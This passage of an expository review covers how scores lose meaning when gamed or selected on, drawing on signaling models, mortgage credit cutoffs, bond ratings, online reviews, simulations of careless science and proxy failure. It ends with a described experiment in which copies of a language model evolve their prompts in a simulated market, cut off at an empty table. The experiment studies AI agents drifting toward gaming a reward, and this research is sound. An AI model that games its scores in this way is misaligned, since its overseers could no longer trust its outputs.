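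The harm is worse if those who are better at gaming the score tend to have lower quality. With a correlation of −0.5 between q and g, a high score becomes a sign of low quality once the total reward per point exceeds 2. Users who rely on old data might well pass that point, but those who keep their predictions up to date never quite reach it, because they give the score less weight as it becomes less reliable.

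The model also assumes that every user of the score wants to know about quality. A company looking for someone to promote its website may be more interested in gaming ability. Frankel and Kartik note that higher stakes make the score more useful to such a company, while making it less useful to users who want to know about quality.

### When gaming leaves the ranking intact

If everyone has the same gaming ability, all scores rise by the same amount. Users subtract that amount and judge quality as accurately as if nobody had gamed. In this kind of competition, which economists call a rat race, the people being scored gain nothing from gaming, but anyone who stopped alone would be underrated, because users would subtract the usual amount from their honest score too.

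The ranking also survives if people differ in how easily they raise their scores, as long as better people always find it easier. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, calculated how much of the benefit people then use up in showing how good they are. In the textbook case, someone whom others believe to have quality θ gets a benefit of θ, and a person of true quality θ gives up a/θ to take an action of size a.

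The ranking is accurate only if no one can gain by imitating someone slightly better, so the cost of the extra action needed must equal the extra benefit. The action must therefore increase at a rate of θ as quality increases, which makes it θ²/2 for a person of quality θ. Dividing by θ gives a cost of θ/2, which is half of each person's benefit.

More generally, the wasted share is β/(β + σ), where β is the percentage by which the benefit grows when perceived quality rises by 1%, and σ is the percentage by which the cost falls when true quality rises by 1%. The share does not depend on the size of the benefit, so if a second user doubles the value of a high score, people spend twice as much and still waste half. Making the test harder doesn't change the share or the total spending, because people do less of the activity as it becomes more costly.

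As more people compete for a prize, they waste a larger share of its expected value. If N people compete for one prize, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and σ equal to 1, they waste (N − 1)/N of its expected value, which is half with two competitors and 90% with ten. Extra prizes reduce the waste.

Some of this spending may be worthwhile because accurate information has value. Frankel and Kartik consider firms that invest more in workers they believe to be better. When β and σ are both 2, sorting the workers is worth the cost only if the standard deviation of their quality is greater than their average quality. If workers are more alike than this, treating them all the same is better.

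Gaming that muddles a score hurts its users, who make worse decisions and may notice that their predictions have deteriorated. When gaming leaves the ranking intact, the waste hurts the people being scored, while the score works as well as ever for its users. A lender or university that only checks whether its score still predicts well would then have no reason to change it.

### When the easiest way to score well is to improve

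People can also raise their scores in ways worth encouraging. Paying bills on time improves a credit score, and so does spreading spending over several cards. An employer who starts checking credit scores gives people a reason to do both. The linear model above treats all effort as gaming. Frankel and Kartik note that users should give the score more weight if effort is productive.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scoring rule can direct people towards a chosen kind of effort. In its model, each kind of effort raises one or more features visible to the evaluator, and people spend a limited amount of effort in the way that benefits them most. An evaluator can get people to study, for example, only if no mix of other activities would raise every feature at least as much with less effort. When this condition holds,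 scoring people by a weighted sum of the features is enough.

Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a pupil's exam mark and 2 points to their homework mark. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework mark. Cheating and copying would take 80 minutes to produce the same gains as an hour of study, 40 minutes for each, so study is more efficient. If the school gives both marks equal weight, an hour of study is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying is worth 3.

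If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the pupil could match an hour of study in 48 minutes. No set of weights would then make study the best choice. The school would have to change the exam or the homework, for instance by making cheating harder.

Other users of a score can undo a well-chosen rule. Suppose a university selects pupils on the exam alone and gives it as much weight as the school does. The exam now counts double, so an hour of study and an hour of cheating are both worth 6. When a second university does the same, cheating is worth 9 and study 8. The school has not changed its rule, and neither university weights the exam more heavily than the school does, but their combined weight makes cheating the better choice. A single evaluator sets the weights in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, whereas here they are the sum of decisions by parties that may never have consulted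 one another.

Many decisions depend on a pass mark, and people's distance from it affects how they try to reach it. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) compares manipulation, which takes little effort but may fail, with improvement, which takes more effort but is certain to work. People just below the pass mark choose manipulation, since they need only a little luck. People further away choose to improve if the effort is low enough, but nobody does if it is very high. Moving the pass mark changes who faces each choice, but the overall pattern depends only on the relative effort and effectiveness of the two methods. Raising the pass mark therefore doesn't by itself get people to improve instead of gaming the score.

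Repeated assessment can help if improvement lasts longer than gaming. A pupil who has learned algebra still knows it next year, while one who copied the answers has to copy again. According to *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), Harris and colleagues extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model in this way and found that the evaluator could then encourage a wider range of desirable behaviour. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) reports simulations of people facing a series of tests, in which never gaming did better in the long run than randomly mixing gaming and improvement.

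## Mortgage scores, bond ratings and online reviews

Before 2008, half a dozen parties might assess an American home loan, and most of them relied on the same few numbers. Economists have since used records of millions of these loans to test whether the numbers became less informative as more parties relied on them.

### One loan and its selectors

Suppose a borrower with a credit score of 621 wants to buy a house and would rather not prove their income. The score, called FICO after Fair Isaac, the company that designed it, predicts whether someone will miss a payment or worse in the next two years, while a mortgage typically lasts 15 or 30 years. It reflects credit history and ignores income and assets.

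A broker finds the borrower and earns a fee if the loan goes through, so the broker cares whether a lender will accept the application. The lender looks at the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and the paperwork. It then sells the loan to a securitiser, often an investment bank, which pools it with thousands of others and issues securities that entitle investors to shares of the repayments. A rating agency puts the same variables into a statistical model, estimates how many of the loans will default and grades the securities. Investors choose securities by grade and yield. If the investor is a bank, its regulator uses the grade to decide how much capital the bank must hold.

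Economists distinguish between hard information, which a lender can document and pass on, and soft information, which it can't. A loan officer who talks to a borrower may learn that the borrower's job is insecure, or suspect that the house is overvalued. Only the broker and the lender are close enough to find this out, and they can't prove it to a buyer of the loan, so no buyer pays them for it. On a low-documentation loan, nobody verifies the borrower's income.

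The parties knew about this problem. *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization* (Frame, 2017) lists their safeguards, including contracts in which lenders vouched for their loans and arrangements that left lenders with part of the risk. But a promise to cover bad loans is worth little if the lender goes bankrupt. Using data from a major national mortgage bank, Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil blame high delinquency partly on heavy use of brokers, which they trace to large lenders' drive to expand.

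### The cutoff at 620

In 1995 Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, advised lenders to be cautious about borrowers with credit scores below 620. Fannie Mae, the other, issued similar guidance. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues argue in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2008) that private securitisers and investors adopted 620 as a rule of thumb, which made loans at or above it easier to sell. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are nearly identical, so if their loans turn out very differently, the way lenders treated them is a likely cause.

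The study covered more than a million subprime loans (loans to people with poor credit) for home purchases between 2001 and 2006. Lenders sold about 110% more low-documentation loans just above the cutoff than just below it. The loans above the cutoff should have performed very slightly better, but they were 10% to 25% more likely to default, a difference of 0.5 to 1 percentage points against a default rate of about 5%. Interest rates, down payments and the incomes of borrowers' neighbourhoods did not change at the cutoff.

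Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders took less care over loans they expected to sell. If so, the effect should be weaker when borrowers document their income, because soft information then matters less. For fully documented loans, lenders sold about twice as many just above the main cutoff of 600 as just below it, but default rates were the same on both sides.

The researchers also used two state laws against predatory lending, which Georgia and New Jersey passed in 2002. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools containing loans from these states. While the laws were in full force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95%, and loans above the cutoff defaulted less than those below it. Both patterns reversed after the states softened the laws. Defaults changed within six months, which gave borrowers little time to raise their scores, so gaming by borrowers is unlikely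 to explain the change. On this account, the score became less reliable because lenders neglected what it left out, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers neglect what the test leaves out.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, offer a different explanation. In its letter, Freddie Mac told lenders how carefully to check each borrower. A score above 660 required a basic review, a score between 620 and 660 a comprehensive one, and a score below 620 a particularly detailed one. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also built the cutoffs into underwriting software, which much of the industry used even for loans it kept or sold to others. Lenders would then check borrowers with scores above 620 less carefully, whether or not they planned to sell the loan.

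Their model shows why a lender might want such a cutoff. Suppose a fraction x of borrowers with a given score would repay and the rest would pay back nothing. Investigating an applicant costs c per dollar lent and exposes a future defaulter with probability s. An investigation saves an average of (1 − x) × s per dollar lent, so it is worthwhile only if x is below 1 − c/s. If an investigation costs 1% of the loan and catches half of all defaulters, the cutoff is at a repayment rate of 98%. Just below the cutoff, investigation removes half of the defaulters and about 1% of loans default. The default rate jumps to 2% just above it, where the lender stops investigating, even though the lender keeps every loan.

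The two explanations make different predictions about the share of loans that lenders sell. The original study could not measure this share because its main data contained only sold loans. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept. They separated jumbo loans, which are too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, from the rest. The table shows how much each rate rose at the cutoff, in percentage points, for loans made from 2003 to 2007.

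| Type of loan | Cutoff | Change in default rate | Change in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the size limit | 620 | +3.3 | −0.6 |
| Within the size limit | 660 | +2.1 | −0.2 |
| Jumbo | 620 | +3.4 | +2.0 |
| Jumbo | 660 | +3.2 | No significant change |

Defaults rose sharply at every cutoff, while the share of loans sold hardly moved. The cutoffs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after private securitisation had shut down. Bubb and Kaufman dispute the evidence from the state laws too. Those laws restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed defaults by themselves. The original study had also found similar default rates on both sides of 620 in the two states when the laws were not being enforced.

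Keys, Seru and Vig replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), using data on both securitised and bank-held loans. They report that securitisation did affect screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share of loans sold and how quickly lenders could sell them. The original team argued that Bubb and Kaufman had wrongly combined two separate markets, one supplying Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other private securitisers. Bubb and Kaufman answered that both kinds of buyer had owned 18% of the loans within the size limit at different times.

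*Screen More, Sell Later* (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2025) measures lenders' care more directly, using the time between a borrower's application and the closing of the loan. Loans to borrowers with credit scores just below 620 took significantly longer to close than loans to those just above, especially when documentation was low. Across the whole sample, loans that took longer to close defaulted less often than their recorded characteristics would predict, and lenders waited longer before selling them.

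Lenders clearly checked borrowers less carefully above a score of 620. But both explanations predict this, and Bubb and Kaufman's results make the cutoff weak evidence that selling loans was the cause. Their explanation still involves a shared score, because two large buyers set a rule for how much checking each score required, and lenders followed it even for loans those buyers would never own.

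### Default models that stopped working

Investors and rating agencies used past loans to estimate how often borrowers with given characteristics would default. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, argue that these estimates went wrong because lenders had stopped collecting the soft information they once used to reject some bad borrowers.

Suppose 100 mortgage applicants have the same credit score and down payment, and ten of them will default, each costing the owner of the loan $60,000. Interviewing all 100 costs $50,000 and identifies five of the ten. A lender that keeps its loans spends $50,000 on interviews and saves $300,000 by rejecting those five. The other five defaulters are among the 95 remaining borrowers, so a model fitted to these loans predicts a default rate of 5.3%.

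If the lender instead sells every loan at a price based only on the score and down payment, it saves $50,000 by skipping the interviews, and the default rate becomes 10%, although the borrowers look the same on paper. Even if buyers notice and pay less, a lender that resumed interviewing could not prove it, so it would not get a higher price. The lender in this example would have a reason to interview only if it bore more than a sixth of the losses. After the crisis, the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 required securitisers or lenders to keep 5% of the risk, which would not be enough here.

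The data fit this account. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% to almost 85%. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates at the start of that period and almost 50% by the end. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information should matter most. This suggests lenders were paying less attention to anything investors could not see.

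Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and applied it to later ones. Of the loans made in 2004, 13.9% defaulted within two years, while the model predicted about 6.1%. For loans made in 2006, the prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. The errors were larger for borrowers with low scores and small down payments, and from 2003 they were also larger for low-documentation loans. When the researchers ran the same kind of test on low-documentation loans made in 1999 and 2000, before most of the growth in securitisation, the average error was close to zero.

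Falling house prices explain part of the failure. According to Frame, prices peaked in July 2006 and fell by more than 27% over the next five and a half years. Rajan and colleagues refitted their model each year with the latest loans, which reduced the error for 2006 to 15.1 points. When they then gave it the actual change in house prices over the following two years, which no forecaster could have known, the error fell to 6.1 points. Falling prices cannot explain the errors for loans made in 2004 or earlier, because national prices were higher two years after those loans were made.

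Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, offer a stronger challenge. They studied mortgages of all kinds made between 2004 and 2016 and found that default models, including machine-learning ones, also failed on loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost disappeared. They argue that the link between what a lender records at the start and a household's later income or house price varies with the economy. A default model's failure is therefore not, by itself, evidence that lenders became careless. More specific patterns, such as the narrowing of interest rates and the larger errors for undocumented loans, are better evidence.

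Frame concludes from the wider literature that securitisation itself may not have been the problem. Lenders made and sold loans that were riskier even by the recorded measures, and investors demanded some compensation for loans with little documentation. Neglecting soft information probably made the losses worse, but a shared score did not cause the crisis on its own.

### Three uses for one bond rating

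The securities made from these loans needed ratings. Securitisers usually divided a pool's repayments into tranches. The junior tranches absorbed losses first, so the senior ones could be rated AAA even if the underlying loans were risky. The issuer chose and paid the rating agencies.

Issuers wanted high ratings because they raised the price of the bonds. Many investors used ratings in place of their own research, and some had rules against buying anything below a certain grade. Regulators used the same ratings to set capital requirements. From 2002, an American bank had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of ordinary mortgages, but only $1.60 against $100 of AAA securities backed by such mortgages. A bank could gain from this difference even if it doubted the rating.

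*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models what happens when regulators reward high ratings. A small reward may make ratings more or less informative. If the reward is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and hands out high ratings, because issuers will pay for the regulatory benefit alone. As in the earlier model of stakes and gaming, a new use for a score can make it less informative for those who already rely on it.

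Issuers could also choose which ratings investors saw. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models an issuer that obtains several ratings and publishes only the highest. Each agency is honest and correct on average. But if their errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of σ, the higher of two ratings overstates quality by 0.56σ on average, and the highest of three by 0.85σ. For a simple bond, the agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by shopping. As securities become more complex, σ grows and so does the bias. Investors could correct for it if they knew how many ratings the issuer had sought, but in the model they treat the published rating as unbiased.

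*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models agencies that can knowingly give a bad security a good rating to earn a fee. If the security fails, investors find out and the agency loses future business. The agency therefore profits from inflating the rating when the fee exceeds the chance of failure multiplied by the value of its reputation. This is most likely in a boom, when failures are rare and many investors trust ratings without checking them.

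Evidence on how much rating shopping matters is mixed. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008, as one would expect if issuers had hidden a worse second rating. He, Qian and Strahan (2016), in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?*, found that among mortgage securities rated below AAA, tranches with a single rating lost more. The initial yields on those tranches helped predict their losses, so some investors had evidently noticed the problem.

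Ratings shopping, in which issuers publish only the most favourable ratings, cannot explain much of the inflation at the AAA grade, because almost every AAA mortgage security had at least two ratings. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, studied collateralised debt obligations, which repackage securities from other pools. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those rated by only one, the opposite of what shopping predicts. They also found that an agency tended to raise its ratings above what its own model supported when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. This suggests that agencies lowered their standards to win business, so issuers had less need to hide bad ratings.

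A second rating was also a weaker check than it appeared, because both agencies relied on much the same hard information. If lenders had stopped interviewing borrowers, both agencies would underestimate defaults for the same reason. This shared error would have remained even if investors had paid for the ratings and issuers had published every one.

### When buyers do the measuring

In online marketplaces, buyers use star ratings to choose sellers and then rate those sellers themselves. The platform may use the same ratings to decide which sellers to show first. Sellers therefore have a lot to lose from a bad rating, and buyers are aware of this.

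In *Reputation Inflation* (2022), Filippas, Horton and Golden studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers and rate them out of five stars. The share of jobs that ended with a perfect rating rose from about a third to around 85% in six years. Ratings could have risen because freelancers improved or poor ones left, so the researchers looked for measures of satisfaction that employers were under less pressure to inflate, including the text of the reviews. They trained a model to predict star ratings from early reviews and applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose much less than the actual ones, so employers were giving more stars for work they described in similar terms.

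The platform also began asking employers for private feedback, a second rating that freelancers and other employers would not see. Public ratings continued to rise, but private ones did not, and some employers gave a freelancer good marks in public and poor ones in private. Later the platform started showing future employers an average of each freelancer's private ratings, so that freelancers couldn't identify who had left a bad one. Even so, the private ratings then began to rise as well.

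Filippas and colleagues propose that ratings rise because employers want to avoid the unpleasant consequences of giving a bad one. A freelancer who expects a bad rating may complain or argue, and some employers feel guilty about harming someone's livelihood. Both pressures grow with the damage the rating does. If the average is 3.7 stars, four stars is a good rating. As more employers avoid trouble by giving five, the average rises, and four stars becomes harmful. Employers who would once have given four now give five, which raises the average again. This can continue until nearly everyone has the top rating, without anyone buying or faking a review.

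*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers used private Facebook groups to recruit people to buy the product, post a five-star review and receive a refund. Ratings, numbers of reviews and sales all rose after recruiting began, but the gains in ratings were short-lived. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews to separate the effect of the reviews from that of advertising and other promotion, and found that the reviews themselves raised sales substantially.

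When Amazon sellers stopped buying fake reviews, their products' average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, particularly for new products. Many customers had evidently bought something worse than the ratings suggested. Fake reviews would do less harm if sellers used them to get good but unknown products noticed. Amazon eventually deleted about half of the reviews of these products, but took more than 100 days on average, by which time the sellers had already made the extra sales.

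Fake reviews and inflated ratings require different remedies. Amazon can look for fake reviews because the people who write them are secretly paid. The inflated ratings in the labour market came from real employers describing real jobs, so a fraud detector would not catch them. Private feedback was more informative only as long as it had no consequences.

### Who could have stopped the decline

In the mortgage market, brokers, lenders and securitisers selected loans in sequence, so a lender that stopped interviewing borrowers passed the consequences to everyone after it. Investors and regulators then used the bond ratings in parallel, which made a AAA rating more valuable to issuers. Online ratings form a loop, because each rating changes the average that people judge the next one against. Mortgages had a slower loop, because lenders and investors relied on default models fitted to old loans,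 and this reliance changed which new loans lenders made.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had the clearest power to enforce better checks. They could sue lenders who ignored their guidelines or stop buying their loans, and Bubb and Kaufman read the cutoffs as evidence that lenders complied. But the two companies could also choose weak standards. Frame notes that they accepted lower credit scores and less documentation during the boom, and the government had to take control of both in 2008. An investor who distrusted ratings could refuse to buy, but could not make lenders interview borrowers. Regulators could have stopped using ratings to set capital requirements, and the Dodd–Frank Act later required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. An online review platform controls who sees each rating and how much depends on it, so it has more power over its score than any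 single party had over mortgage ratings.

All of these scores still carried some information. Fully documented borrowers with credit scores just above 620 still defaulted less than those just below. Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery (2010), in *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom*, found that riskier pools of mortgages received a smaller share of top ratings, even though standards slipped between 2005 and 2007. Among pools with the same rating, those with many low-documentation loans did worse. The rating still helped investors compare pools made at the same time from similar loans, but it was a poor guide to how many borrowers would default. Similarly, clients could still treat a freelancer's three-star rating as a warning, but they could no longer use five-star ratings to tell the best freelancers from acceptable ones.

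## Selection that no one intends: scientific careers and simulated AI markets

Mortgage lenders and online sellers know what a good score is worth to them and act on it. A score can also fail when nobody reacts to it. Suppose the bakeries in a town use different recipes, and customers buy the cheapest loaf. The more expensive bakeries close, and newcomers copy the recipes of those still open. After a few rounds, the town's bread is worse, although no baker changed a recipe.

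Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, take three conditions for natural selection from Darwin. Individuals must vary, the variation must affect who survives or reproduces, and newcomers must inherit it through genes, teaching or imitation. Selection can then occur without anyone understanding the process or wanting its result.

### Labs that publish more train more successors

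The goal of science is true and useful findings, but scientists are often scored by the number of papers they have published. Research groups differ in how carefully they work. Members of groups that publish more find it easier to get jobs and grants, and their students carry the group's habits into labs of their own.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 labs that test hypotheses, one in ten of which is true. A lab detects a true effect with probability W. It reports an effect that does not exist with probability

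α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e),

where e is the effort it puts into avoiding mistakes, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort takes time, so a lab starts a new study in any given period with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. Journals accept every new positive result and no new negative ones. The labs begin with W = 0.8 and e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%.

These formulas show what a lab gains by being careless. With W fixed at 0.8, its average output over 100 periods is:

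| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 19.9 | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 67% | 68.0 | 8.0 | 60.0 |

The most careless lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it tests more hypotheses, but 88% of its papers are wrong, compared with 36% of the careful lab's.

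In each period, the oldest of ten randomly chosen labs closes. A new lab replaces it and copies, with small random changes, the methods of the most successful lab in another random ten. When effort could vary through this copying, it fell steadily and false findings came to dominate the literature. No lab in the simulation cheats or adjusts its methods to get ahead, and each keeps its initial level of effort.

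Replication did not stop effort from falling in the simulated labs, even though Smaldino and McElreath made the penalty for a failed replication 100 times the value of the original paper and let every replication be published. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Unless other labs repeat every study several times, some careless labs escape detection, and these publish the most.

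*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that, because of a mistake in the original program, a lab's inherited tendency to replicate other people's work had no effect on what it did. With the mistake corrected, replication made up nearly all research after about 730,000 periods. But journals in the model accept any replication, even a careless one, so labs that replicated with little effort did best. Once effort had dropped far enough, labs doing careless new research did even better, and replication declined. The false-positive rate still ended at 67%, as in the last row of the table, so the main conclusion held.

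A different assumption about effort can reverse that conclusion. In the original model, more effort only slows a lab down. In *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), labs that make more effort also choose better hypotheses, for instance by working out a theory first. The share of a lab's hypotheses that are true rises from 1% at minimum effort to about 20% at e = 5, and approaches 25% as effort increases further. The model then has two stable outcomes. A community that starts out careful enough stays careful, because a lab that cuts its effort picks worse hypotheses, its tests still reject most of them, and it publishes less. In a community that is already careless, almost every test comes out positive, so better hypotheses hardly add to a lab's output and effort keeps falling.

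When Stewart and Plotkin gave every lab the better hypotheses regardless of effort, effort collapsed as before. Better hypotheses helped only when labs had to work for them, because effort then raised the score as well as the goal. The careful outcome also requires good methods. With the figures above, it disappears if even the most careful lab cannot get its false-positive rate below about 8%. Whether counting papers ruins a field therefore depends on how much care adds to a lab's output there, which neither model measures.

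### Who relies on publication counts

Evidence from real careers shows strong selection on output. According to figures that Smaldino and McElreath cite, evolutionary biologists whom France's national research centre hired in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those it hired in 2013 had published 22. Some of this increase may come from papers having more co-authors. The words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" also became at least 25 times as common in biomedical abstracts between 1974 and 2014, which is another sign of competition.

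Evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Smaldino and McElreath gathered 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it did not improve over the period, although methodologists had been complaining about low power since 1962. Small studies are cheap, so selection for output would help explain why they persist. But the model predicts a decline, which the data do not show.

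The preference for positive results is easier to demonstrate. Some journals now offer registered reports, in which they review a study's plan and commit to publishing the study before anyone knows the results. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) point out in *Open science and modified funding lotteries* that these papers contain far more negative results than the general literature.

Researchers can game citation counts too. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that they have h papers with at least h citations each, and some people have raised theirs by citing themselves. In one demonstration, researchers put six fake papers by an invented author on a university server and filled them with citations to their own work. Their h-indices on Google Scholar jumped.

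Several parties use these scores, and each gives the others a reason to do so. A university might hire people with long publication lists because funders give grants to such people, while funders can defend their choices by citing the applicants' posts at good universities. Both look at which journals the papers appeared in and judge a journal by its impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive. Editors therefore favour striking results, and authors look for results that editors will like. This is called proxy complementarity, meaning that each party's pursuit of its own score makes the other parties' scores worse measures.

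In the earlier model of gaming, each user gave a score less weight as other users arrived and the score became less informative. A university, by contrast, may give publications more weight because funders do, since a researcher who wins grants brings in money whether or not the papers are sound. Even a university that distrusts publication counts would lose that money by ignoring them. AI tools that draft papers also make a long publication list easier to produce.

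### Competition among people who care about the goal

The simulated labs have no aims, but real scientists usually want their results to be true. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, asks whether such a motive can stop the decline. The 100 people in the model choose how hard to work and may care about the goal, but whether they keep their place depends on their score.

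The model represents the score and the goal as two directions with an angle γ between them. A person's way of working points in a direction θ, measured from the score, and their effort e is how far they go in that direction. They then contribute

e × cos θ to the score and e × cos(γ − θ) to the goal.

If γ is 0°, the score tracks the goal perfectly. At 90°, working purely for the score does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it does harm. Most of the simulations use 45°. Someone who works purely for the score then adds 0.71 to the goal for every point of score, and someone who works purely for the goal adds 0.71 to the score for every point of goal. The second person therefore needs 1.41 times as much effort to match the first person's score. The burden of effort rises with the square of effort, so if the two are equally talented, the second bears twice the burden for the same score.

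Competition, c, is the share of people whose scores fall below a survival threshold. At c = 0.9, only the top 10% are safe. People weigh their effort against the satisfaction of contributing to the goal and of being above the threshold. Being below it hurts 2.25 times as much as being the same distance above it pleases. This figure comes from prospect theory, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Anyone below the threshold may be replaced. The replacement inherits the way of working of someone above the threshold, with a small random change, but not that person's talent.

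Over 100 rounds, with people who do not care about the goal, an intermediate level of competition (about c = 0.6) served the goal best. With little competition, nobody works hard and talent makes little difference to who stays. With too much, people who see no chance of winning stop trying. Those whose work is aimed at the goal are among the first to give up, even if they are talented, and people who work for the score replace them.

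A manager who watches only the score can easily choose too much competition. When Braganza set the angle to 90°, the score still peaked at a competition level of about 0.6, but progress towards the goal peaked at a much lower level.

Over 10,000 rounds, caring about the goal stopped the drift towards the score partway, because people whose work had become too remote from the goal got too little satisfaction from it to make the effort to stay above the threshold. The stopping point depended on the angle and on how much people cared. It was much the same at every level of competition, though the drift reached it sooner when competition was fiercer. The level of competition that served the goal best fell to about 0.2. In science, no one party can choose that level, because it depends on the number of applicants for each post or grant.

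Braganza describes the end state as lock-in. People value the goal and know they are contributing less to it than they could, but the system stays where it is. Anyone who turned back towards the goal while others did not would have to work harder for the same score or risk being replaced. In another version, where people could change their own way of working at any time, they settled about twice as far from pure score-chasing. This suggests that giving people freedom to choose their methods protects the goal, provided they care about it.

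The best levels of competition, 0.6 and 0.2, are less robust than the finding about motivation. When Braganza made people's satisfaction rise linearly with their score and changed the rule for replacing them, effort no longer peaked at an intermediate level of competition, but concern for the goal still stopped the drift.

### Proxy failure in general

Braganza later worked with a neuroscientist, a biologist and an economics researcher to look for a common mechanism behind such cases. They call it proxy failure in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024). They expect pressure towards it when something rewards or selects individuals by a proxy that can be gamed. Selection will eventually produce gaming, even if it acts only on random variation.

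In one of their examples, a zoologist saw 18 newborn opossums reach their mother's pouch, where they competed for 13 teats. Speed is a reasonable sign of health, so the race should leave the mother with the healthier young. But newborn marsupials have unusually strong forearms, and John and colleagues suggest that a weaker newborn that puts its growth into its arms can beat a healthier one that develops evenly.

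If selectors respond by demanding more of the proxy, they can create what John and colleagues call a proxy treadmill. In early human pregnancy, the mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a hormone that mimics it, mothers' bodies came to require more, and embryos now produce very large amounts. School grades and publication counts have inflated in a similar way. Selectors may also add new criteria, such as extracurricular activities for university applicants, which people then learn to meet. As in a rat race, the ranking may still be informative.

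An institution that stops competing on a metric puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals continue. When Princeton University tried to curb grade inflation, no other university followed. Students began to rank Princeton lower, and it eventually gave up the policy.

Proxies also form chains. A company that wants profit may judge its sales department by revenue, and the department may judge its staff by the number of calls they make. Staff can raise that number by hanging up early, which reduces the department's revenue and the company's profit. John and colleagues call such a chain a proxy cascade and argue that pressure from the top limits how bad the lower measures can get. A firm whose measures track profit too poorly may go bankrupt, so its managers have a reason to correct them. Because these corrections protect profit, they protect customers only as far as profit depends on serving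 them well.

Other forces can keep a proxy aligned with its goal. Some signals are hard to fake because achieving the goal produces them. People may also care about the goal, as in Braganza's model. Or the system may collapse, as one did in Hanoi. In 1902, colonial officials there paid for rat tails to reduce the number of rats, and some residents began breeding rats. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats, and the city had more than before.

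This theory predicts a pressure, but the outcome depends on what resists it. That makes the theory hard to refute, because whether a score fails or holds can be explained by how strong the resistance was. John and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested their claim that more complex systems are more prone to failure. The theory is more useful for working out where resistance should be weak. John and colleagues expect lasting failure where the selectors themselves face little selection. Academic science seems to be such a case, since a university or funder can back unreliable research for years without going out of business. The cascade also assumes a single chain of command, whereas a lab answers to journals, universities and funders at once, and no organisation that depends on good science to survive oversees all of them.

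### Twenty chatbots in a market

All of these models specify in advance how carelessness gives an advantage. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) left this open in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* by using real language models. In each of 25 rounds, they gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem, such as finding the difference between two products of five-digit numbers. The copies, or agents, differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task.

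Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the same model rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement. They told neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts the rules of the market. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so none of them could plan to exploit the market.

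In a third condition, without payments or bankruptcies, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. This showed how prompts would change through copying alone. An earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes on cooperation between language models had no such comparison, so it could not rule out that the rewriting itself caused the changes.

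The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
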